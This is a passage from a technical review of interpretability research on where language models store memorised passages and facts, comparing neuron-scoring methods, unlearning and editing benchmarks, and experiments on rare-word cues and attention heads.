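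A single concept cell or entity cell can respond to more than one person or name. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone. These neurons seem to group people by association, whereas the three shared entity cells group names by their last word.

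Neuroscientists disagree about what human concept neurons detect, much as one can disagree about whether neurons in language models detect words or identities. A recent study proposed that some concept neurons respond to faces that look alike rather than to related people. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once, used a weak criterion for a response, and recorded responses that came too late, after more than 400 milliseconds, to reflect visual perception. A neuron that responds selectively to a concept in one form may also not respond to it in another. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 neurons responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the matching written name. A handful of successful alias tests is therefore weak evidence for conclusions about 200 entity cells.

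The comparison is closer for storage. Arruda and Quian Quiroga regard concept cells as pointers to details held elsewhere in the brain, and entity cells most plausibly play a similar role. But concept cells can also learn quickly. Some began to respond to the experimenters, whom the patient had only just met. Entity cells cannot learn this way because their weights are fixed after training.

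## Scoring neurons for memorised text and checking the scores against known storage

The search for entity cells starts from a name and ranks neurons by how consistently they respond to it. Another kind of search starts from a passage that the model can recite, such as the opening of a poem, and ranks MLP neurons by how much each one contributes to the recitation. These scores don't measure which words activate a neuron, so a neuron could rank first for a poem without being selective for any word in it. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) compared five such scores, partly by writing sentences into known neurons and testing whether the scores could identify those neurons.

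### Activation, zeroing, gradients and masks

The score that takes the least compute is the size of a neuron's activation during the recitation. It needs only one run of the model, which takes about 0.3 seconds per passage in Pythia 6.9B. But the BERT experiments showed that highly active neurons may have almost no effect on the output.

Zeroing measures each neuron's effect directly by silencing it and recording how much worse the model predicts the passage. This takes a separate run for every neuron, or 8.5 hours per passage in Pythia 6.9B. The 500 passages in the comparison would have taken nearly six months, so Chang and colleagues left zeroing out for that model. Zeroing also misses neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make the model produce the next word of a poem. Silencing only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero, even though silencing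 both would stop the model from producing the word.

Integrated gradients are the method that Dai and colleagues used to find "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that contribute most to a fact. Their formula is

$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt $x$, and $P_x$ is the probability of the right answer at a given activation. The integral adds up the changes in this probability as $\alpha$ raises the activation from zero to $\bar w$, in practice in 20 steps.

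If only one neuron moves, the integral is $P_x(\bar w)-P_x(0)$, which equals the effect of zeroing the neuron. The method gives a different result only when all the neurons in a layer rise together, as in the version that Chang and colleagues tested. In the example above, the word's probability would then reach its maximum when A and B were halfway to their normal values, and each would get half the credit. Raising neurons together is also faster, because one gradient computation covers a whole layer. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. BERT has about 37,000 MLP neurons, too many to process separately in that time, so their software must have done something similar. In Pythia 6.9B, the method takes about 43 minutes per passage.

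The last two scores come from pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing parts it can do without. The researcher multiplies every neuron's activation by a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, freezes the model's weights, and trains only the mask:

$$\min_{m}\;\ell_{\text{mem}}(m)+\lambda\sum_{l}R(m^{l})$$

The first term is the model's prediction error on the passage. The second penalises the mask in each layer $l$ for keeping neurons, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The neurons with the highest mask values after training are the ones the model most needs to recite the passage. One version, called Slimming, starts every value at 1 and takes 12 seconds per passage. The other, Hard Concrete, uses random mask values during training to push them towards exactly 0 or 1, and takes about a minute. Both are sensitive to settings such as $\lambda$. They can also miss duplicates,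 since keeping A alone is enough for the recitation and incurs a smaller penalty than keeping both A and B. If a researcher then deleted A, B would still produce the word.

### What a knowledge neuron responds to

The figure of about four knowledge neurons per fact doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs, because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold to keep the number in a chosen range. For each wording of a fact, they first kept every neuron that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only the neurons that recurred in a set share of the wordings, starting at 70 percent and adjusting that share until the average number of neurons for each type of fact fell between two and five.

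The identified neurons affect the answer. Doubling their activations raised the probability of the right answer by 31 percent on average, whereas doubling those of the highly active neurons lowered it by 1 percent. The identified neurons also responded to more than a name. Their activation averaged 0.49 on web text that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer blanked out, and 0.02 on text with only the first half. The two neurons for Ireland's capital reached 6.4 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and 1.3 on one that praised it as a destination.

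Neither "Ireland" nor "Dublin" therefore seems to be enough to activate these neurons. This may be partly because the researchers measured them at the blank. Most of the neurons are in BERT's top layers, and they may respond to the answer the model is about to give. Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that most scores of this type find only the neurons that contribute directly to the prediction, and miss the earlier neurons that activate them. These scores would miss a detector for "Ireland" in an early layer. This could explain why knowledge neurons are mostly in late layers and entity cells mostly in early ones.

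### Writing a sentence into known neurons

Any score will rank some neurons highest, whether or not they store memorised text, so researchers can only check a score on a case where they already know which neurons store the text. Comparing two rankings doesn't help, because they can agree and both be wrong.

Suppose that 100 of a model's 10,000 neurons hold a sequence and that a method's top 100 include 49 of them. Its recall is 49 percent. A random choice of 100 neurons would include only one on average, since

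$$100\times\frac{100}{10{,}000}=1$$

The method clearly finds some of the neurons that store the sequence, but deleting its 100 top-scoring neurons would leave 51 storing neurons in place and remove 51 that have nothing to do with the sequence.

Chang and colleagues created such cases with their injection benchmark. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. For each sentence they made a fresh copy of the model, picked 1 percent or 0.1 percent of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only the output vectors of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested how well each method identified those neurons when it selected the same number in every layer.

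The table shows percent recall in the smallest GPT-2 model for a larger set of 328 sentences. Each sentence was stored in 0.1 percent of the neurons, or about 37.

| Method | Top 0.1% of neurons | Top 0.2% | Top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 58 | 82 | 95 |
| Slimming | 59 | 84 | 95 |
| Integrated gradients | 53 | 73 | 84 |
| Activation | 11 | 27 | 53 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

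The first column understates how well the methods work. The top 0.1 percent is three neurons per layer, but a random draw puts five or six in some layers and none in others, so even a perfect method would reach only about 78 percent. In all four models the two pruning methods did best, and activation did worst, though still far better than chance.

Recall was higher when the sentence was stored in 0.1 percent of the neurons than when it was stored in 1 percent. The researchers suggest that the information is more concentrated in the smaller set. With more neurons available, some may have stored nothing, and the benchmark would count these as misses.

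Memorised text is easier to locate in this set-up than after ordinary training, which can spread a passage over any of the model's weights. Here training can use only 37 output vectors, so it probably has to give each one an unusually strong effect on the sentence, and most of these scores measure such effects.

The benchmark also shows that neurons can store text without being selective for its words. Training changed what the chosen neurons write but not their input vectors, so they detect the same patterns as before. The researchers picked these neurons at random, so few if any can have been selective for a word in the sentence, yet together they store all of it.

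### Deleting the neurons that a method finds

The deletion benchmark uses passages that models memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models. Given 32 tokens of a passage, the model reproduces the next 48 almost exactly. Automatic searches found fewer than ten passages for GPT-2 XL, so the researchers searched by hand for texts it might have memorised, such as poems, Bible verses, addresses and the order of the planets, and collected 105.

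For each passage, they silenced the top-scoring neurons in every layer except the lowest, then measured accuracy on that passage and on all the others. Accuracy is the share of tokens in the continuation that the model predicts correctly when given the correct text up to that point. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from about 99 percent when they silenced 0.5 percent of the neurons.

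| Method | GPT-2 XL: target | Others | Pythia 2.8B: target | Others | Pythia 6.9B: target | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
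| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The pruning methods again did best at finding neurons that matter to the target. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the mask evaluating many neurons at once. Zeroing measures each neuron's effect exactly, but removing the neurons it picks as a group does less damage than removing those picked by pruning, as one would expect if passages have duplicate neurons like A and B.

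Integrated gradients affect other passages less than Hard Concrete does, but they also erase less of the target, so it is fairer to compare the methods at similar levels of forgetting. In Pythia 6.9B, silencing only 0.1 percent of the neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the target's score by 29.2 points and that of other passages by 3.8. Integrated gradients produced similar drops of 32.3 and 4.9 points at 0.5 percent. The results for GPT-2 XL are similar. Integrated gradients are clearly more selective at the same level of forgetting only in Pythia 2.8B.

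These results are for large groups of neurons. In GPT-2 XL, 0.5 percent is about 1,500 neurons, and silencing them still left the model with more than 40 percent of the target's tokens. When the researchers silenced the same number of neurons in a single layer, the model forgot much less of the target, except at the bottom of the network, where silencing neurons also damaged the other passages. A memorised passage therefore seems to be spread over most of the model's depth, which is hard to reconcile with storage in a single neuron or even a single layer.

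*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* reports that most earlier strategies, including those of Chang and colleagues, trade speed against effectiveness, and that its own method, Balanced Subnet, does better on several measures.

### LACUNA and the precision of unlearning

An unlearning method can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether it changes the weights that hold the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for this purpose, fixing where the information would be stored before training on the data. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, random 5 percent of the model's individual weights, excluding a few components such as the last two layers. They then trained the models on ordinary text mixed with text about these people. Ordinary text could change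 any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. The models did not memorise enough when each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights.

They used three methods to remove details such as email addresses for three of the groups while keeping those of the other three. They measured precision as an AUROC for how well a method's changes separated the weights of the targeted groups from all others. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose where to edit beforehand, scored between 0.500 and 0.501. SimNPO, which can adjust all the weights, scored between 0.512 and 0.516. All three were at or barely above chance, even though each score was the method's best across several ways of measuring the change.

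SimNPO still did well when judged by the model's outputs, which is the usual standard. In the smaller model, it cut the share of correct tokens in the email addresses to 18 percent. The low precision shows that a method can stop a model from producing information without specifically changing the weights that hold it.

However, the test disadvantages methods that work with larger units. Because the chosen weights are scattered at random, each group contains about 5 percent of the weights in almost every neuron. A method that edits whole neurons or layers could not separate the groups, even if it were good at finding natural memories. LACUNA also evaluates unlearning methods, so it does not assess the five scores that Chang and colleagues compared.

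### Whether finding the location helps to change the content

Many researchers have treated a successful edit as proof that they found where a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact by causal tracing. For the Space Needle, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92, which falls to 0.001 when the researchers add noise to the name. They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most probability are the ones that carry the fact.

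Next they used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, to write a false answer into different layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact. But edits to layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, tended to work slightly worse when tracing had found the fact there, with a correlation of −0.13. Across all edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

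One weakness is that ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time in every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percentage points of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, and that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to.

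These experiments are about layers, so they don't show that scores for neurons are wrong, but they do remove successful editing as an argument for them. Dai and colleagues changed a fact by editing its knowledge neurons, which showed that those neurons could control the answer, though an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a model carries information, which they distinguish from where it is best to intervene.

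*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) criticises causal tracing because it finds components that affect the output, including those that only extract an answer already present in the residual stream. It hypothesises that edits to the feed-forward layers that look up the fact will last better than edits to the extracting components, which leave the answer in the stream, where an attacker could find another way to extract it.

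Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose where the models would store new information, so the location was known. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 90 percent of a set of questions and answers about fictional writers, then on the remainder while changing only a random 10 percent of the MLP output vectors. They then tried to make each model forget the remainder by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent. Across four unlearning methods, they found no significant difference between the two choices in how well the model forgot the target and kept everything else. In the Llama model, changing either set of vectors could also reproduce, about equally well, the layer outputs of a model that had never seen the material.

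They also compared three published ways of choosing which neurons to change, one of them based on activation. Choosing neurons at random gave a better overall balance between forgetting and keeping than all three.

LACUNA's results seem to suggest the opposite. Boglioni and colleagues included an "oracle" that used a simple unlearning method but could change only the weights assigned to the groups it had to forget. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it forgot the target details and lost at most 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while SimNPO lost between 25 and 31. The researchers then retrained the models on other personal data to see whether the deleted details would come back. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted recovery of phone numbers and driver's licences equally well.

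Both studies can be right. Lee and colleagues measured the model's output straight after unlearning, when changes in another region could cancel the effect of the stored information without removing it. Retraining might undo this. But the oracle and SimNPO differ in their unlearning procedure as well as in the weights they can change, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of location. Isolating it would require applying the oracle's procedure to an equally large set of weights that don't store the information, then retraining in the same way.

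Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, provide evidence closer to the level of single neurons. They collected hundreds of parameter vectors from two models, and each vector seems to encode a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly kept the models from using them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder for an attacker to recover. This is some of the best support for local storage, though finding hundreds of these vectors doesn't show how many concepts have one.

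### Whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge

A second objection is that the scores may not identify stored facts. The knowledge-neuron thesis extends the key-value reading of feed-forward layers to facts, which Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call an oversimplification in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied the same search to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and found neurons that influence it too. If the method works equally well for grammar, the neurons it finds for Ireland's capital may hold a pattern of word use rather than a fact. The researchers also found that changing these neurons' activations had only a limited effect on which answer the model chose.

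Dai and colleagues measured a 29 percent fall in probability, which is compatible with this. If "Dublin" starts at 60 percent and the next most likely answer is at 20 percent, a 29 percent fall leaves "Dublin" at about 43 percent, and the model still gives the right answer.

The objection about grammar depends on what counts as knowledge. It matters little for removing memorised text, because a stored pattern of words is what a developer would want to delete. The weak effect on answers is the more serious problem. One possible explanation is that the model stores facts in more than one place. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* that different knowledge neurons can store the same fact.

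*Knowledge Localization* (2024) accepts that tying each fact to a fixed set of neurons is too rigid and ignores attention. It revises the thesis, proposing that the relevant neurons depend on the query. An editing method based on this idea changed facts more successfully. But if the neurons change with the wording of a question, they are less like a fixed address for a fact.

### One sequence or many

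The neurons these methods find are not specific to one passage. When Chang and colleagues silenced the neurons for one address in GPT-2 XL, the model also got worse at recalling other addresses. The same happened between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, and the methods could not separate the order of the planets from the order of the zodiac signs. The model may have learned the literary passages together, because some web pages collect famous quotations from many sources.

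Some of the neurons may support recitation in general. In Pythia 6.9B, silencing the neurons that Hard Concrete found for one passage cut accuracy on other memorised passages by 14.7 points on average. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only about a tenth on ordinary text. However, recitation may be easier to disrupt than the prediction of ordinary text.

Two newer studies suggest that the overlap comes at least partly from the models, rather than entirely from the methods. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neurons for one type of fact, such as birthplaces, overlap with those for other types even when the facts are about different subjects. It also found that the choice of internal signal affects which neurons a search picks out. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) changed only the model,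 keeping the data and three unlearning methods the same. Models that represent different things more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep.

The injection benchmark could help settle this question for memorised text. Each copy of a model currently holds only one new sentence. If researchers wrote two related sentences into separate sets of neurons in the same copy, any confusion between them would come from the scoring method.

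## Whether distinctive words act as the address of a memorised passage

Chang and colleagues deleted neurons and left the prompt unchanged. Researchers can also change the prompt to see which words recitation depends on. Suppose a model has memorised both *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Frankenstein*. Most words in a prompt from either book, such as "the" and "said", appear in both. A few, such as "dormouse", appear in only one. The hypothesis is that a few of these distinctive words determine which passage the model recites.

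A word could cue a memorised passage even if no single unit in the model is where the passage is looked up. Researchers can show that a word is a cue by changing words in the prompt, but to show that a unit is the lookup location, they have to change the unit itself.

### Cues in human memory and in attention

Dinh and colleagues took the idea from the encoding specificity principle, which Tulving and Thomson published in 1973. It says that recall depends on how much a cue overlaps with what the person originally took in. Someone who learned the word "bank" in a sentence about fishing should recall it more easily from "river" than from "money".

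Dinh and colleagues combine this principle with cue-based retrieval, a theory of sentence comprehension that Van Dyke and Lewis proposed in 2003. In "The letter that the boy found was torn", a reader who reaches "was torn" must retrieve "letter". According to the theory, the reader matches cues, such as being something that can tear, against all the candidates at once. Attention also compares a query with every available key in parallel. Dinh and colleagues therefore treat the query as the cue, the key as the index and the value as the content.

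However, the two theories are about different kinds of memory. Cue-based retrieval is about words in the sentence being read, which correspond to text already in a language model's context. Encoding specificity is about memories formed earlier, which are closer to memorised text. The continuation has to come from the weights, so a key at "dormouse" could at most help the model find it.

Dinh and colleagues tested the roles of keys and values by swapping them between prompts of equal length with different answers, such as one about Ireland's capital and one about Norway's. When they swapped only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in about 50 percent (OLMo 2) to 90 percent (Qwen 2.5) of cases. Swapping keys and values together produced the other answer every time. Swapping only the keys rarely did so, but left accuracy on the original question at around 30 to 40 percent.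 These results fit the proposed roles but don't show that values store facts. A value taken from "Norway" might already carry "Oslo", or it might carry only the country's name, which later layers use to look up the capital.

The researchers cite an unlearning method by Eldan and Russinovich as evidence that distinctive words serve as cues. The method replaces a topic's keywords with generic placeholders, after which the model has trouble recalling facts about the topic.

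### Changing one word of the prompt

The best-known evidence that distinctive words act as cues comes from GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave the model the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the originals. The tokens matched exactly for 442 paragraphs.

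They then replaced each of the 50 prompt tokens in turn with a random one. In one paragraph, a sign-up notice for a newsletter about Washington politics, replacing the word "email" cut the number of correct tokens from 50 to 5, although the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. In other paragraphs too, replacing any one of a few distinctive tokens, some early in the prompt, had an effect of up to this size.

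The measure exaggerates such effects because it stops counting at the first mistake. A score of 5 means that the sixth token was wrong, but the rest could still be right. This happened in another example, a notice from *The Nation* magazine. After the change, the model began its continuation with "03" instead of "three actions" and so scored zero, although it had clearly retrieved the passage, since it reproduced the rest word for word. In the newsletter example, however, the model described the newsletter instead of continuing the original text.

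"Email" is also an unlikely address for this notice, since almost every sign-up form contains the word. "Washington" and the newsletter's name identify the text much better. The result shows that the continuation depended on "email", perhaps because the word indicated what kind of text to write. It doesn't show that "email" distinguished this passage from the others.

On average, replacing a token disrupted memorised paragraphs less than other paragraphs. This counts against a single fragile address, but it would fit a prompt with several cues, any one of which is enough for recall. Replacing one token at a time can't detect such cues, just as silencing one neuron at a time misses neurons that duplicate each other. Detecting them would require replacing pairs or larger groups of tokens.

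### An attention head that favours rare words

Stoehr and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model involved in recitation. They calculated how strongly each weight affected a combined goal of making a memorised paragraph less likely while leaving the model's other continuations unchanged. The effects were spread over many layers, but the value weights of attention head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer if the count starts at 0) stood out.

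To see what the head attends to, they ranked the tokens in each prompt from rarest to most common in the corpus and added up the attention each rank received from the first generated token. The correlation between rank and attention was −0.97, so the rarest tokens received the most attention. In the newsletter notice, the head attended most to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended most to punctuation and common words.

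The correlation could be this strong even if rarity only partly determines the attention a token gets, because adding up attention over many paragraphs averages out differences between individual tokens. Repeated tokens also share a rank, so many paragraphs have no tokens at the highest ranks, which lowers the total attention at those ranks whatever a head attends to. The comparison with other heads is more convincing, since head 2 preferred rare tokens most strongly.

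The researchers hypothesise that the model may compute a signature for each paragraph from a "bag of its rare words" and use this signature to look up the paragraph. A combination of words would be a far more specific address than a single word. Many texts contain "queen", but few also contain "dormouse" and "treacle". There are about 167 billion ways to choose three words from a list of 10,000 rare ones.

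Even if the hypothesis is right, the head would gather cues for every paragraph, and the text itself would be stored elsewhere. The researchers made the model forget memorised paragraphs by adjusting only the 0.1 percent of weights that most affected this goal. This worked at least as well as adjusting every weight, while adjusting a random 0.1 percent failed. The result suggests that the relevant weights are somewhat concentrated, but they were not confined to the head. Copying activations between original and altered prompts also pointed to other components. The researchers did not test whether silencing the head stops recitation.

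The choice of paragraphs may also have influenced which head stood out. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found that 54 percent of the samples were code. Code follows strict rules, so a model can often work out much of the continuation from the prompt without having stored it. Dentan and colleagues think the early-layer head may mainly help the model guess in this way.

### Order, position and meaning

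Several results suggest that recall of a memorised passage depends on the order of its rare words and on whether they come before or after the missing text. If the rare words were enough to identify the passage, neither should matter much.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models on data with 100 new sequences inserted repeatedly. They also tried shuffling the tokens in these sequences, which kept all the rare words. In nearly all their comparisons, the models memorised longer stretches of the originals than of the shuffled versions. If unusual tokens were the main thing a model needed for recall, the shuffled versions should have been memorised at least as well. But shuffling also makes the continuation harder to learn, so the lower recall could reflect weaker storage instead of weaker cues. A cleaner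 test would train on normal text and shuffle only the prompt.

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained Llama 3.2 models to fill gaps in text, using a corpus with repeated excerpts from Project Gutenberg books. The models could use words on both sides of a gap, but exact recall depended strongly on the text before it, and the text after it was not enough by itself. Distinctive words can occur on either side, so this result is hard to explain with a bag of words alone.

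Position within the input matters too. According to *Apertus* (2025), a report on two open models, Xu and colleagues found that the first tokens in the context window trigger the strongest recall, and that recall weakened as the prompt moved further from the start. A word that seems to be an effective cue may therefore work partly because of its position, so researchers should test it in several positions.

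Huang and colleagues also found that Pythia 6.9B could sometimes produce a memorised continuation after they replaced a word in the prompt with a synonym or another name of the same type. These replacements worked more often than random ones. The researchers conclude that no particular token has to be present. The cue is apparently more abstract than a word, such as an internal state that several similar words can produce. The entity cells similarly responded to several spellings and translations of a name.

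The last token needed to start a recitation can also be an ordinary one. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M reproduces exactly. They shortened the prompts until the model departed from the original text, to find where it was just short of reciting. One prompt named a South Korean fencer, Kim Woon-sung, and the model was about to continue with "who" where the memorised text had a full stop. The prompt already contained the most distinctive words, but the model needed the full stop to continue with the memorised text.

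Many of these passages are short biographies of athletes with almost identical wording, so the name may matter less than it would in a novel. Still, the example shows how a common token can determine which of two continuations follows when a rare word fits both.

### Suppressing keywords in selected attention heads

Dinh and colleagues used the book passages from their ranking experiment to test keywords inside the model, without changing the prompt. Wherever a keyword occurred in the input, they set its key vector to zero at selected heads and measured how much of the 40-token continuation the model could still produce.

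They compared three lists of 20 keywords per book. One came from GPT-4o, one from the units that responded most to GPT-4o's words, and one from LXT, the method that traces an output back to input tokens. As a control, they zeroed the keys of as many randomly chosen non-keyword tokens as there were keywords in the input.

In six models, they changed one to four of the attention heads that had responded most to the keywords. In Llama 2 7B, for example, they changed two of its 1,024 heads. In OLMo 2 13B, they changed every head.

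Zeroing the words from LXT reduced recall most, followed by those from the top units and then those from GPT-4o. However, the LXT list did not have the most distinctive words. It includes common words such as "had" and "her", so zeroing its words altered far more of the input. Zeroing them also made the models' text more repetitive and less like human writing.

In most models, suppressing the words on any of the three lists reduced recall more than suppressing random words did. This supports the claim that keywords are cues, at least at the heads in question. The exceptions were Llama 2 7B and 13B, where suppressing keywords had no clear additional effect. Dinh and colleagues attribute this to these models' smaller vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens compared with about 128,000 in Llama 3.1. A smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces, which could weaken the effect, but they did not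 test this explanation. The *Alice* keywords that seemed to describe the book well came from Llama 2 7B, so a convincing list does not guarantee that suppressing its words will have a special effect.

OLMo 2 showed the largest contrast. Zeroing keywords sharply reduced recall, while zeroing random words had little effect. Dinh and colleagues conclude that this model relies almost exclusively on keywords for retrieval. But the intervention changes every attention head, so it cannot show where retrieval happens. It also disrupts everything else the model does with those words through attention, including tracking who is in the scene.

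The same problem may affect the other models to some degree. If the next 40 words include "Alice" twice, the model could get the name from its memory of the book or copy it from the prompt. Suppressing "Alice" in the prompt interferes with copying. If the model then wrote another name both times but got everything else right, its recall would fall from 1 to 0.95 without any loss of memorised text. One wrong name could also cause it to stop reproducing the passage. Testing only passages whose continuation does not contain the suppressed words would help distinguish impaired memory from disrupted copying.

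Random words are also a weak control, since most words in a novel are common. Neither this experiment nor the ranking experiment includes a comparison with equally rare words from the same passage. If suppressing "hastily" did as much damage as suppressing "dormouse", the model would depend on rare words in general.

The experiment also doesn't test the proposed memory locations. Dinh and colleagues suggested that single key coordinates might be such locations because one coordinate in each model ranked far above the rest. But they suppressed whole heads, which have up to 128 coordinates each in models like Llama, and never the top-ranked coordinate alone. To show that the coordinate matters, they would have to change only that coordinate. Their control compared different words at the same heads, so to show that the heads matter, they would also have to suppress the same keywords at other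 heads.

### Why a zeroed key still receives attention

Dinh and colleagues describe zeroing a word's key as equivalent to having no other word attend to it. This is incorrect. A zero key gives a match score of 0, and softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight. Suppose a keyword has a score of 3 and the only two other words have scores of −1 and −2. The keyword's share of attention before and after zeroing is

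$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{-1}+e^{-2}}\approx 97.6\%,\qquad \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-1}+e^{-2}}\approx 66.5\%$$

The keyword still gets about two thirds of the attention. Zeroing a word's score can even increase its share. If the keyword starts with a score of −2 and the other two words have scores of 1 and 0, zeroing the keyword's score raises its share from 3.5 to 21.2 percent.

To remove a word from a head's attention, a researcher has to set the word's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. Models use the same method to stop tokens from attending to later ones. In the first example, the other two words would receive 73 and 27 percent of the attention.

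The random-word control partly addresses the problem, because the random words' scores are also set to 0. But the size and direction of the change depend on a word's original score. If keywords usually have high scores at the chosen heads, setting those scores to 0 changes attention to keywords more than attention to random words, and the comparison is still informative. If many keywords have negative scores, the experiment makes the model attend to them more. The reduction in recall would then be evidence that disturbing attention to keywords harms recall, but not that the model had been using them as cues.

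Even with the word completely removed at two heads, other heads could still attend to it, and earlier layers might already have copied information about it to neighbouring tokens. A small effect on recall would therefore not rule out the word as a cue, though it would suggest that the chosen heads are not the only way it influences recall.

### Many triggers in one passage

An address in the strict sense would select the whole passage at once. Huang and colleagues tested whether any part of a prompt does this. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with the stream from unrelated text, then checked whether the model still produced the right token at each point in the passage. If one state encoded the whole passage, replacing it should have affected every token.

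They found no such state. Some tokens in the passage depended on the prompt, but others depended on nearby grammar, such as a closing bracket that matched an earlier opening one. The share that depended on the prompt fell as the recitation went on. In sequences without a clear structure, tokens depended more on relatively rare words in the prompt, which gives the rare-word hypothesis some support.

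Because they replaced one state at a time, they may have missed states that can substitute for each other. A second comparison still supports their conclusion. A control model trained on the same data without the new sequences correctly predicted about 25 percent of the tokens in the memorised passages, so a model can store some of the words and work out the rest from its general knowledge of language.

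For the remaining tokens, they copied internal states from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model. Copying from a single layer often made the control model produce the next memorised token, and sometimes the next two, but almost never four. Each state seems to contain enough information to produce only one or two tokens, so the model has to keep using new states, which may depend partly on the words it has just produced.

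More than half of the copied states that worked still did when the control model used its own weights for the layer in question. Much of the processing in recitation is therefore ordinary language processing. Huang and colleagues also report that models could memorise new sequences with their attention heads frozen, so a model can learn a new passage without changing the weights that compute its keys. Existing keys may help to find the passage, but the new information must be stored outside the attention heads.

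Dentan and colleagues come to a similar view from attention patterns. They trained small classifiers on the attention weights of three Pythia models to separate text that a model had memorised and could not easily guess from text that it could guess or had not memorised. Attention to the few preceding tokens in the last layers distinguished the first group. They interpret this as the model filling gaps between tokens that the prompt had triggered. However, they combined the heads in each layer before training the classifiers, so they could have missed an individual head that attends to distant rare words. They also did not test whether changing the attention would stop recitation.

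### Shared components

Experiments that silence parts of a model give mixed evidence about where memorised passages are stored. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tested 64 sequences that Pythia 1B had memorised, leaving out code and repetitive text. With the first attention head in layer 0 silenced, the model could still reproduce only 6 of them exactly. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose by about 0.25 on other text, equivalent to a 28 percent rise in perplexity. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, but it covered only three attention layers in each model.

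Exact reproduction is again a strict measure, because a sequence counted only if the model got all 32 tokens right. If the model got each token right 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce about 10 percent of the sequences exactly, which is close to the share it still reproduced after the head was silenced. Silencing the head may therefore have introduced occasional errors into passages that the model could still mostly reproduce.

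A head in layer 0 receives only the embeddings, so it can respond to which words are present and where, but not to meaning that later layers compute. It could therefore plausibly detect word cues. But Eichin and colleagues did not test whether it attends to rare words, and it might do something more basic, such as joining the pieces of split words. Silencing it affected nearly all the sequences, so it can't be where any one of them is stored.

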